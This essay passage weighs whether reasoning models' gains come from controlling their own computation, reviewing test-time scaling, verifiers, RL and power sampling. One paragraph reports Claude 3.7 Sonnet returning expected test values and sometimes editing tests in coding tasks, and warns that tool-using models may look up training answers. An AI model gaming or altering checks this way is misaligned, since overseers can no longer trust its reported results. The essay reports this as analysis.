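### Control over thinking

Gwern lists how long to compute among the choices a network can make during one computation. R1 is a documented example, as it produces longer reasoning on harder problems even though nobody sets a length for each question.

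According to Lin's account of Qwen, many people on the team hoped at the beginning of 2025 to build one model that would infer from the prompt whether to answer at once, think for a while or spend much more computation, but this was difficult. Qwen3, released that year, could answer with or without thinking and accepted a thinking budget, a limit that the user or developer sets on thinking tokens. A person therefore still made part of the choice about how much the model would think.

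Combining the two modes was hard mainly because of the training data. A good model for routine business tasks is brief and follows the requested format, while a good reasoning model explores alternatives at length. Lin reports that unless developers mix the two kinds of data carefully, the thinking becomes bloated and indecisive, and the ordinary answers become less reliable and more expensive. Later in 2025 the team released separate thinking and non-thinking models.

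Anthropic kept both modes in one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but let the user choose between them. Lin thinks the effort settings of OpenAI's GPT models point towards something better, "a policy over compute, rather than a binary switch". In RL, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, so the phrase is close to a summary of Gwern's argument. But Lin is describing a goal, and a person can still adjust an effort setting.

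Gwern's list also includes control over intermediate results, which gates provide in a recurrent network. o1 does something comparable in its chain of thought. In an interview summarised by Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, OpenAI researchers discussed how o1 backtracks and corrects itself when it has more time to think. Developers had struggled to get earlier models to do this, and o1's approaches sometimes surprised the researchers.

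This match is inexact because a reasoning model, unlike a recurrent network, can't discard what it has stored. Each action only adds text to the end. If the model writes 398 and then finds that the answer is 408, both numbers stay in the text, and it has to learn to rely on the later one.

### From thinking to tools

Reasoning models match Gwern's list most closely in their use of outside resources. The list includes external software, large databases and the internet, and reasoning models now use all three while they think.

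Reasoning models can use tools without any change to the way they write. In an example from RLHF Book's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, a lecture on the history of tool use, a model writes a short program that calculates pi. Software outside the model runs the program and adds the result, pi to 50 decimal places, to the model's text, and the model continues writing from there. Researchers studied reasoning and tool use separately until a method called ReAct put both into a single stream of text. Every modern agent follows this pattern, according to the lecture, and o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, calls tools inside its chain of thought.

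Putting tools and reasoning in one stream doesn't by itself give the model control over them. In many early systems, an external prompt managed tool use. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent models*, regard this as a limit on a reasoning model's autonomy. They combined supervised fine-tuning with RL to train a model to decide when and how to use external tools, and to switch between reasoning and action as it works. RL reinforces useful tool calls in the same way that it reinforces "Wait".

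Supporters of the prediction can see this as an example of Gwern's remark that "agent AIs want more agency". Gwern expects it because there is "no hard Cartesian boundary between an algorithm & its environment". Many layers lie between the core of a program and the outside world, and the more of them the program can control, the more it can do.

If a model answering a hard question about trade between two countries can only write text, it can check its arithmetic only by redoing it, and it may well make the same mistake. If it can run code, it gets an independent result. If it can search, it can find figures that it could not work out by thinking. The question and the reward stay the same, and the user still receives only an answer, so a developer who cares only about correct answers has a reason to add each tool. This is the strongest part of the case, because adding tools for this reason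 produces a system that acts even though no one set out to build an agent.

Developers describe the step in similar terms. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said it had used RL to train the model to use tools and to reason about when to use them. xAI wrote that its Grok 4 Fast "was trained end-to-end with tool-use reinforcement learning", as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. Anthropic's Claude 4 could alternate between reasoning and tool use, and Lin notes that Anthropic named coding, long-running tasks and agent workflows as its main goals. The newsletter Turing Post (2025), in a guide to reasoning models updated in July 2026, no longer treated reasoning as a separate part of the market. One of its examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, can continue a single train of thought across several tool calls, and users can adjust how much it reasons.

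However, not every model learned to think at length before it learned to use tools. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) credits RL with making agentic models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 possible. Anthropic added extended thinking only with the next version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. RL could evidently produce a useful agent that had not first learned to think at length, so control of thought may be a less important step toward agents than the o1-to-o3 sequence suggests.

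The extension also took a lot of work. Lin explains that training a model on maths problems requires only a program that checks the answers, while training it to use tools requires running browsers, search engines and secure places to execute code. If the model has to wait for a test to finish, expensive processors sit idle.

Tools also give the model more ways to cheat. A model with a search engine might learn to look up the answers to its training questions, and a coding model might find the solution elsewhere in the files it is working on. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Anthropic's report that, in some coding tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned the values the tests expected instead of writing a general solution, and sometimes changed the tests. A higher score after a developer adds tools may therefore overstate the improvement in ability, and it supports the prediction only if the tasks offer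 no such shortcut.

### Gwern on o1 as a source of training data

In a January 2025 comment quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), Gwern argues that OpenAI builds a model like o1 largely to produce training data for its successor, and only partly to serve customers. Any question o1 gets right can become a training example for o3. If o1 reaches the right answer only after dead ends, developers can remove them and train the successor on the clean version, which gives the successor "a more refined intuition".

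In the earlier multiplication example, the clean version would go straight to 408, without the wrong number or the "Wait". A successor trained on enough clean versions like this should tend to get such products right the first time.

The remark supports the view in one respect. Gwern argues that a tool AI "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps", because it only makes its best guess from a fixed set of data. A model that can try several approaches and recover from mistakes will solve some problems that its base model almost never would, and those solutions are new data, better than the model could have written in one go. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a more direct case from July 2025, when two OpenAI researchers boasted that they had used their latest agent to train a better version of itself.

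The essay described a more ambitious process, though, in which a network selects the examples it would learn most from. In the procedure Gwern describes for o1, the developers could pick the problems, check the answers and edit the transcripts, and o1 would only have to solve the problems it was given.

In another respect the remark counts against the view. The successor in the example doesn't check its multiplication, and doesn't need to. It quickly predicts what the earlier model had to work out by deliberation, and prediction is what tool AIs do. If this worked for most of the questions that customers ask, developers would still need agency over computation to make their models, but they could sell customers a quick and cheap predictor. Competition would then spread these predictors, while the agents used to make them could stay inside the laboratories.

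A reasonable reply is that a model with better intuition can spend its thinking on problems that defeated its predecessor. Gwern's own example of a successor, o3, thinks at length and also uses tools. On this account, each generation solves by intuition some problems that earlier models had to deliberate over, then deliberates about harder ones. The need for agency therefore never disappears, although any particular question may stop requiring it.

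DeepSeek's experience suggests that the conversion isn't automatic. When DeepSeek trained on R1-Zero's solutions, it preferred examples that kept the reflection and checking, and its distilled models also learned to write long chains of thought. Work by Maini (2025), listed in Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, examines why even non-thinking models have started "thinking out loud" and connects the habit to their training data. In both cases, reasoning text in the training data seems to have produced more reasoning text. Neither case tests Gwern's proposal, which depends on removing the dead ends first. A proper test would train a successor on the clean transcripts and measure how many of the hard problems it solves without writing anything before its answer.

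### What the case depends on

Reasoning models do several things on Gwern's list, but the case also needs the second of the four claims, that the gain comes from letting the model choose. R1 spends more tokens on hard problems, so it gets more computation as well as a choice about where to use it, and a model that runs code gets exact arithmetic as well as a choice about when to calculate. Comparing these models with ones that had to think for a fixed time, or run code on every question, would help show whether the choice matters. Lin believes it does, and writes that excessive visible reasoning is often a sign of weak allocation, in which the model fails to prioritise. This is an experienced developer's judgement and isn't based on an experiment.

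The case also depends on the fourth claim, that competition spreads these systems because controlling their computation makes them better at answering. In the statements that Yudkowsky and Soares collect, companies instead promise that agents will get work done, as the economic argument predicts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and change what companies produce. Microsoft devoted its 2025 developer conference to the "age of AI agents". The companies could have made the same promise if agents answered questions no better than tools.

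Tool use makes the two reasons especially hard to separate. A company that buys a coding agent gets a system that repairs bugs itself and is also better at finding them because it can run the tests. The purchase supports the fourth claim only if the company would have paid extra for the diagnosis alone.

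## The view that the gains come from more computation, not from choosing it

Reasoning models use far more test-time compute (computation spent on answering a question) than the chat models they beat. A sceptic can therefore accept that they are better but doubt that the reason is their control over their own computation. On this view, accuracy rises with test-time compute whoever allocates it, so a tool that ran for longer would do as well. A person or a short program could decide how long it runs. Fojo and colleagues, for example, set a network's number of passes by hand, and it did as well as Graves's adaptive network.

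*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post about o1 and o3, says that spending more computation at run time reliably improves a model's performance, which is the premise of this view. But the post also credits RL with improving the chain of thought, so it only partly supports the view. Methods that work from outside the model and need no learned control support it better.

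### Voting and best-of-N

In majority voting, a program puts the same question to the model many times and returns the most common answer. This works only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer on 20% of its attempts and its other attempts are spread over dozens of wrong answers. A large vote will almost always return the right answer. But if the model makes the same mistake on 30% of its attempts, a larger vote is more likely to return that mistake.

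That may be why taking a vote among 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score on the 2024 AIME by only 4 points. Voting helped slightly more on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, where OpenAI reported that it raised GPT-4o's score from 50.6% to 56.1%. But o1 scored 77.3% on GPQA with a single attempt, and a vote among 64 added less than a point.

Best-of-N sampling replaces the vote with a checker, usually known as a verifier. The model makes $N$ attempts and the verifier picks one. If the verifier is perfect, one correct attempt is enough. When each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of success is

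$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If a model solves a problem with probability $p = 0.2$ on each independent attempt, eight attempts all fail with probability $0.8^8 \approx 0.17$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 83%, up from 20% for a single attempt, although the model itself is no better. The share of problems that at least one of $k$ attempts solves is called pass@k, or coverage.

The calculation wrongly assumes that all questions are equally hard for the model. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that solves the average MATH problem on 27% of attempts. By the formula, ten attempts should include a correct one 96% of the time, but the model's success rates on the individual problems give 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

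Repetition alone can still achieve a lot. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, try to fix real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. However, the benchmark supplied the tests that identify a working fix, and a company with a new bug would have to write those tests first.

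OpenAI has a similar result from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The contest version of o1 scored 213 points when allowed up to 50 submissions per problem. When allowed up to 10,000, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, with no strategy for choosing what to submit. The contest's scoring system served as a perfect verifier.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Most verifiers err. Software tests miss bugs, and a language model that grades solutions will accept some that only look right. Let the verifier accept a correct attempt with probability $q$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. Then an attempt is both correct and accepted with probability $a = qp$, and the verifier accepts it, correct or not, with probability $s = qp + f(1-p)$. If the system returns a random one of the accepted attempts, Iyengar proves that its chance of success is

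$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr).$$

The part in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, and it approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The fraction $a/s$ is the share of accepted attempts that are correct. It doesn't depend on $N$, so more attempts can't raise the system's accuracy above it.

The table applies these formulas to an invented model that succeeds on 20% of attempts on average. In the last column, the model succeeds on 40% of its attempts at half of the questions and never solves the other half.

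| Attempts | Perfect verifier | Verifier also accepts 10% of wrong attempts | Perfect verifier, uneven questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 8 | 83% | 66% | 49% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 71% | 50% |

Of every 100 attempts in the third column, the verifier accepts all 20 correct ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones. So 20 of the 28 accepted attempts are correct, which gives the 71%.

Real verifiers also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of 500 MATH problems fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges, so adding more judges would mostly repeat the error. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the accuracy of majority voting on MATH stalled near 43%, although the samples included a correct answer to 98% of the problems.

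Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested whether a weak model can catch up with a strong one by making repeated attempts. They accepted programs that passed the ordinary tests of two programming benchmarks, then ran those programs through much more thorough tests. The weaker the model, the more often its accepted programs were broken. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

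They also calculated how many attempts are worth making if a broken program that passes the tests does some harm. The best number was often below 10, even when they ignored the expense of running the attempts, because the problems that need many attempts are also the ones where bad solutions most often pass the tests. This limit doesn't apply in formal mathematics, because a proof checker never accepts a false proof.

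This seriously limits the view, but it doesn't show that learned control does better, because a reasoning model is also an imperfect verifier of its own work.

### Search over partial solutions

A verifier can also score partial solutions. In beam search, the model writes several versions of the first step of a solution. A process reward model, a network trained to score individual steps, rates them. A program then drops the weak ones, has the model continue from the best, and repeats this until the solutions are complete. In lookahead search, the model also writes a few steps past each candidate before the program selects which candidates to keep. The language model only proposes steps, and the program selects which ones get more computation.

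Some of the most impressive results for this view use a process reward model. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model beat both o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on two sets of competition mathematics problems, and used computation more efficiently, once the researchers had found the best outside method for it. A 1-billion-parameter model beat one with 405 billion on one of the two sets. These results are strong evidence for the view if the small models had never learned to manage their own thinking. They are weaker evidence if a small model was distilled from a reasoning model, since it would bring learned control with it. The best method also varied with the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem, so someone still had to choose well.

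o1 does without such a program. The explanation in *o1 a technical primer* is that RL trained it to search implicitly, within its chain of thought.

### o1's accuracy against computation

In the curve from OpenAI's announcement, o1's accuracy on AIME rises with the logarithm of test-time compute, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. In an invented example, if going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens adds 5 points, then going from 16,000 to 32,000 also adds 5 points but takes sixteen times as many additional tokens.

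The curve looks like good evidence for the sceptic, particularly since OpenAI mentions that it normally tested o1 at its "maximal test-time compute setting", which implies that people there had some control over how much o1 computed. But people can give a model more computation without the model being able to use it. Epoch AI points out that models such as the original GPT-4 got sharply diminishing returns from longer chains of thought when users simply asked them to think for longer. RL on reasoning tasks changed this. OpenAI's announcement gives no token counts, so outsiders can't tell whether one attempt by o1 used more or less computation than 64 by GPT-4o.

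In a comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, Gwern agrees that more search at run time helps up to a point, writing that it "juices your score immediately, but asymptotes hard". Gwern argues that if more search were enough, computers would have solved chess in the 1960s, because it is easy for them to examine more positions per second than a grandmaster. The hard part is examining the right positions, which is why Gwern would use o1's solutions to train a smarter successor.

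### Matching the method to the question

Shortly before o1 came out, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined how best to use a fixed amount of test-time compute. Its model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, is now very old, but the study's design is still instructive. The researchers used 500 MATH problems to test search guided by a process reward model, and revision by a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to correct its previous answers. They also sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty, according to how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts.

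The best method depended on problem difficulty and compute budget. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N when the budget was small, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew. On easy problems, more beam search made results worse, apparently because it found solutions that scored well with the reward model but were wrong. On the hardest fifth of problems, no search method made much progress.

Revising answers one after another narrowly beat making the same number of independent attempts. Revisions alone worked best on easy problems, while a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts worked best on harder ones. But later revisions made about 38% of correct answers wrong, so the researchers needed a vote or a verifier to pick the best answer from the whole chain.

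Snell and colleagues then used the best method for each level of difficulty. With revisions, this beat best-of-N using as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 64 samples instead of 256. With search, it nearly beat best-of-N with a similar reduction in computation. This counts against the sceptic's claim that accuracy rises with computation no matter who allocates it, because the same amount of computation produced higher accuracy when the method suited the problem's difficulty.

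This result isn't clearly evidence for agents either. The researchers, not the language model, worked out which method suited each difficulty level and applied it by rule, so the model was closer to a tool used according to instructions than to an agent. They also left out the computation used to judge difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem, far more than the rule saved. They suggest training models to predict difficulty directly, or to switch between assessing a problem and solving it. A model that switched in this way would have something close to agency over its computation.

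They also asked when extra computation can replace a bigger model. A model with $M$ times as many parameters costs $M$ times as much both to train and to run. If a developer keeps the small model and spends the difference on answering, it can afford

$$M + 3\,\frac{D_{\text{train}}}{D_{\text{answer}}}\,(M-1)$$

times as much computation per answer. Here $D_{\text{train}}$ is the number of tokens in its training data and $D_{\text{answer}}$ is the number it will generate in use. Their larger model had about 14 times as many parameters. If the small model generates 0.16 tokens for every token of training data, it can spend about 258 times as much per answer. If it generates 22, it can spend only about 16 times as much, because the saving from training is spread over so many answers. The small model generally won on easy and medium problems with light use, and the larger one on hard problems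 or with heavy use.

Gwern objects that Snell and colleagues looked at average performance with fixed models, when the hardest problems are likely to be the most valuable. Extra computation helped least on those problems, so this is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the study to argue that a small tool can simply run for longer.

### s1 and budget forcing

The model s1 is the closest thing to a tool with a timer. To make it, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on 1,000 questions with chains of thought written by Gemini Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model. They chose the questions from about 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors and involved no RL.

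They then replaced the model's own decision about when to stop with an outside rule that they named budget forcing. If the model reaches a maximum number of thinking tokens, a program inserts the marker that ends its thinking, and the model has to answer. If the model produces that marker too early, the program replaces it with "Wait". In one example, s1 counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop. After the inserted "Wait", it counts again and finds three.

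| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH (500 problems) | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1, no budget forcing | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1, budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the first three scores in that column are 8, 15 and 17 correct answers. Fine-tuning on the Gemini examples added seven correct answers and the timer added two. The gain levelled off after six insertions of "Wait", and blocking the end marker too often could make the model loop. The choice of word mattered slightly, since blocking the marker twice gained one AIME problem when the program wrote "Wait" and none when it wrote "Hmm", "Alternatively" or nothing.

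Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, argues that s1's accuracy rises with more computation mostly because tight limits hurt it by cutting the model off. When Wu imposed maximum lengths on ordinary chat models, their accuracy also rose as the limit was loosened. Inserting "Wait" to make a model keep reasoning was unreliable. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its answer, and scored 77.8% with zero, one or two insertions. s1 sometimes switched back and forth between a right answer and a wrong one, so there was no way to tell when to stop inserting without already knowing the answer. Wu contrasts this with R1-Zero, which learned through RL to use more computation and performed better than it ever had before.

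In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) sampled five solutions to each question from R1, some of its distilled versions and two other reasoning models. The longest solutions were about twice as long as the shortest but not consistently more accurate, and correct solutions were shorter on average than wrong ones to the same question. This doesn't mean that thinking is harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues, who saw a similar pattern with s1, suspect that long chains are often the ones where the model went wrong early and had to backtrack.

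When Zeng and colleagues prompted the models to keep revising, fewer than 10% of wrong answers became right. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model kept its original wrong answer 72% of the time. For R1 and Alibaba's QwQ reasoning model, independent attempts reached a correct answer on more problems than repeated revision did. This favours the sceptic in one way, because an outside program that restarts the model can make better use of extra computation than the model does when forced to continue.

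s1 is better described as having borrowed agency than as a tool with a timer. Most of its improvement came from imitating a reasoning model and was there before the timer was added, when s1 still decided for itself when to stop. The timer doesn't depend on the question, so it interrupts right answers as readily as wrong ones. Majority voting among up to 64 attempts by the original Qwen model never caught up with s1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the later version, s1.1, learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought instead of Gemini's, and R1 had learned partly by RL.

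Muennighoff and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that the model could already reason after pretraining and the 1,000 examples only activated the ability. Their grader judged only 53.6% of the example solutions to be correct, which is consistent with this explanation. If they are right, much less of s1's reasoning ability came from Gemini than it seems.

### More thinking, more training and who pays

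Larger studies have since found that more computation usually helps, though how much it helps varies. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated over 30 billion tokens with eight open models on four sets of reasoning problems. No single method of using computation was always best, but the best result for a given type of model rose steadily with the amount of computation.

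On questions that mainly require knowledge, more thinking does little. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at higher effort with almost no change in accuracy. Some models, such as GPT-5 mini, made up more false answers when they thought for longer. Google's Gemini 2.5 models did improve, but largely because their original token budgets were too low for them to finish reasoning. These results are a problem for a simple version of the quantity view, but letting models control how long they think didn't help either, since neither a fixed budget nor a good decision about when to stop can supply a fact that the model never learned.

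Iyengar's study is the most recent attempt to allocate computation from outside the model. His method fits the formula for imperfect verifiers to a small set of questions with known answers, then chooses how many attempts to make, which models to use and how much checking to do. The method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best allocation in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tried fell at least 2.5 points short of it in at least one setting. So the allocation affects performance, but a formula can choose it.

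The philosopher Toby Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how using more computation for each answer changes the economics of AI. According to Epoch AI, Ord suggested that pretraining may be approaching its limits and that developers might put the next hundredfold increase in computation into generating answers. Each additional customer would then be expensive to serve, which would undermine a business built on high upfront costs and cheap use, and might make room for smaller companies. Ord also raised the opposite possibility, that developers would keep most of their computation to themselves and use reasoning models to write training data for their successors.

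Epoch AI expects neither, because developers could already balance computation in training against computation in use, for instance by training a smaller model on more data, and earlier evidence suggested that they should devote roughly equal amounts of computation to each. Epoch AI acknowledges that data on reasoning models was very limited and that its guess was speculative.

Both sides assume that longer thinking produces better answers, so that point can't settle whether it matters which computation a model chooses. If the gains come purely from running for longer, developers have to pay for the extra computation with every answer, whereas if RL teaches a model to get more from each token, they pay for the training behind that part of the gain only once.

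There is less public evidence about how gains grow with RL compute. OpenAI's announcement shows o1's accuracy rising with the logarithm of RL compute too, which implies that each tenfold increase in training compute brings roughly the same improvement. Epoch AI was optimistic that developers could afford several such increases. It cited an estimate that the RL stage of R1 cost about $1 million, which is more than DeepSeek's own later figure but small beside the tens of millions that leading developers often spend on pretraining. Even if accuracy rose steeply with RL compute, the sceptic's question would remain open. R1-Zero's chains of thought grew longer during training, so a model with more RL may score higher because it thinks better or simply because it thinks for longer.

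## The view that pretraining supplied the skill and a better sampler could draw it out

Muennighoff and colleagues suspected that their 1,000 examples had only activated an ability that s1's underlying model already had from pretraining. Some researchers suspect the same of RL. On this view, a base model was trained on so much worked mathematics and code that it can already write correct solutions, including ones that backtrack and check, but it does so rarely, and RL makes such solutions common. Having the model manage its own thinking would then be only one way to draw out the skill, and imitation, a better prompt or a better way of picking tokens might work as well.

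Some odd results make this view plausible. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, cite experiments in which RL improved mathematical reasoning although the reward had little to do with correctness, or even favoured wrong answers. They also cite work in which a single training example produced most of the gain usually attributed to thousands of examples. A model can hardly learn new mathematics from one example, so it probably had much of the ability already.

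### Base models with hundreds of attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL with verifiable rewards. For mathematics, they used base versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, along with RL-trained versions that other groups had released. The mathematics tests ranged from GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, to the 2024 AIME. They also tested models on programming and questions about images. They scored each pair by pass@k, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, because a model that usually fails a problem may still be able to solve it.

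With one attempt per problem, the RL models did better than their base models. On AIME, two of the strongest were almost 30% ahead. But the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection. The table gives their GRPO results on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, the 500 MATH problems used in earlier experiments.

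| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

As training went on, pass@1 rose and pass@256 fell. The table shows, however, that after 150 steps the trained model was still slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues tried five other RL algorithms, and the models trained with them were also slightly ahead there. Their summary that base models surpass RL models on every benchmark once $k$ is large is therefore a little too strong, though none of the six trained models gained as much as two points at 256 attempts on either test.

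The base models could solve almost all the problems that the trained models solved. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a batch of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model did not solve.

A model that answers often enough will sometimes get the right number by bad reasoning, which could inflate such counts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems.

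A base model without RL training solved an AIME problem using the kind of backtracking that made R1-Zero's "aha moment" famous. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model derives a negative number of residents, writes that this is impossible, and starts again. It then reaches the equation 900 = 1,924, writes that there is still an error, and tries a different approach that yields 73, the correct answer. Yue and colleagues picked this solution by hand from 2,048 attempts.

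"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that RL with verifiable rewards makes a model find correct solutions more efficiently, but that its reasoning ability stays within the limits of the base model. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's samples outperformed its base model however many attempts the two were given, because the samples came from a stronger model. The paper attributes RL's limit to the model learning only from its own attempts, which pretraining largely determines.

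### One attempt against 256

An invented example shows how the curves can cross. A base model solves each of 100 problems on 5% of its attempts. After RL, it solves 90 of them on 60% of attempts and can no longer solve the other 10. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 5 problems on average and the trained model solves 54. The base model moves ahead at 45 attempts per problem. By 256 attempts, it has solved nearly all 100, while the trained model remains at 90.

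Someone who asks a question once gets only the first attempt. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the model with 150 steps of training solved a quarter of the Omni-MATH problems on the first attempt, and the base model solved a tenth. The base model's lead at 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can pay for that many and recognise the right one. That may be realistic for a program with complete tests, but it isn't for most questions, and Iyengar's experiment with Llama showed how much a majority vote can miss even when the correct answer is among the samples. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of what a model can do, not to assess its practical usefulness.

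The comparison gives the base model 256 times the computation and a perfect checker, so the crossing has little bearing on whether a system that chooses its computation does better than one that doesn't when both use the same amount. It is relevant to the third of the four claims, that systems learn to choose through RL. If the base model already backtracks, it didn't have to learn backtracking through RL.

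Even if RL only makes solutions that the base model might have written more likely, it could still add agency over computation as defined here. Controlling a process means reliably taking the right action at the right moment, which for a language model means giving the right token a high probability. A base model that only occasionally catches its own mistakes doesn't have this control. The elicitation view is therefore a serious rival only if something other than learned control can make good solutions as likely as RL does.

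### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, propose such a method. It uses no training, no checker and no data beyond the base model itself. A language model gives a probability to every possible text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Karan and Du raise that probability to a power $\alpha$ and rescale, so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

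$$p_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}.$$

If one solution is twice as probable as another and $\alpha$ is 4, it becomes 16 times as probable. The method assumes that correct solutions tend to be among those to which the model assigns the highest probabilities.

Most chat systems already have a setting called temperature, and lowering it looks like the same operation. But low temperature raises the probability of each next token to a power separately, without regard to what can follow it. A two-token example, adapted from Karan and Du, shows the difference. A model can write only the tokens a and b, and gives these probabilities to the four possible texts:

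$$p(aa)=0,\quad p(ab)=0.45,\quad p(ba)=p(bb)=0.275.$$

Suppose a model can produce three texts, one that begins with a and has probability 0.45, and two that begin with b and have probability 0.275 each. The first token is then a with probability 0.45 and b with probability 0.55. With a power of 2, low-temperature sampling squares these two probabilities, which gives 0.203 for a and 0.303 for b. Power sampling squares the probability of each whole text before adding them up, which gives $0.45^2 = 0.203$ for a and $0.275^2 + 0.275^2 = 0.151$ for b. After rescaling, low-temperature sampling starts with a about 40% of the time and power sampling about 57%.

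In a maths problem, b would be a common opening that leads to many mediocre solutions, and a would be a less common one that leads to a single convincing solution. Power sampling takes into account the solutions each opening leads to.

The sum in the formula runs over every possible text, so nobody can compute it. Karan and Du avoid computing it by using the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a 1953 method that needs only the ratio of two probabilities.

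1. Generate a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and write everything after it again.
3. Decide at random whether to keep the new version, with a probability that depends on how it compares with the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add the next block and go back to step 2.

If $x$ is the current text, $x'$ the new version, and $q(x' \mid x)$ the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$, the probability of keeping the new version is

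$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(x')^\alpha\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\, q(x' \mid x)}\right).$$

The two $q$ terms correct for the model proposing some texts more often than others. In the simplest case, where the model rewrites at its normal temperature, the fraction reduces to $(p(x')/p(x))^{\alpha-1}$. A more probable version always replaces the old one. With $\alpha = 4$, a version half as probable replaces it one time in eight. Karan and Du rewrite at low temperature, which changes the correction but not the principle.

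The procedure resembles a reasoning model's backtracking because it returns to an earlier point and tries again. But the program, not the model, controls this process. It chooses the point at random and applies a fixed rule to the result.

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO on three small models. The GRPO versions were trained on MATH problems. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming exercises.

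| Model | Test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| | GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| | GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
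| | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| | GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

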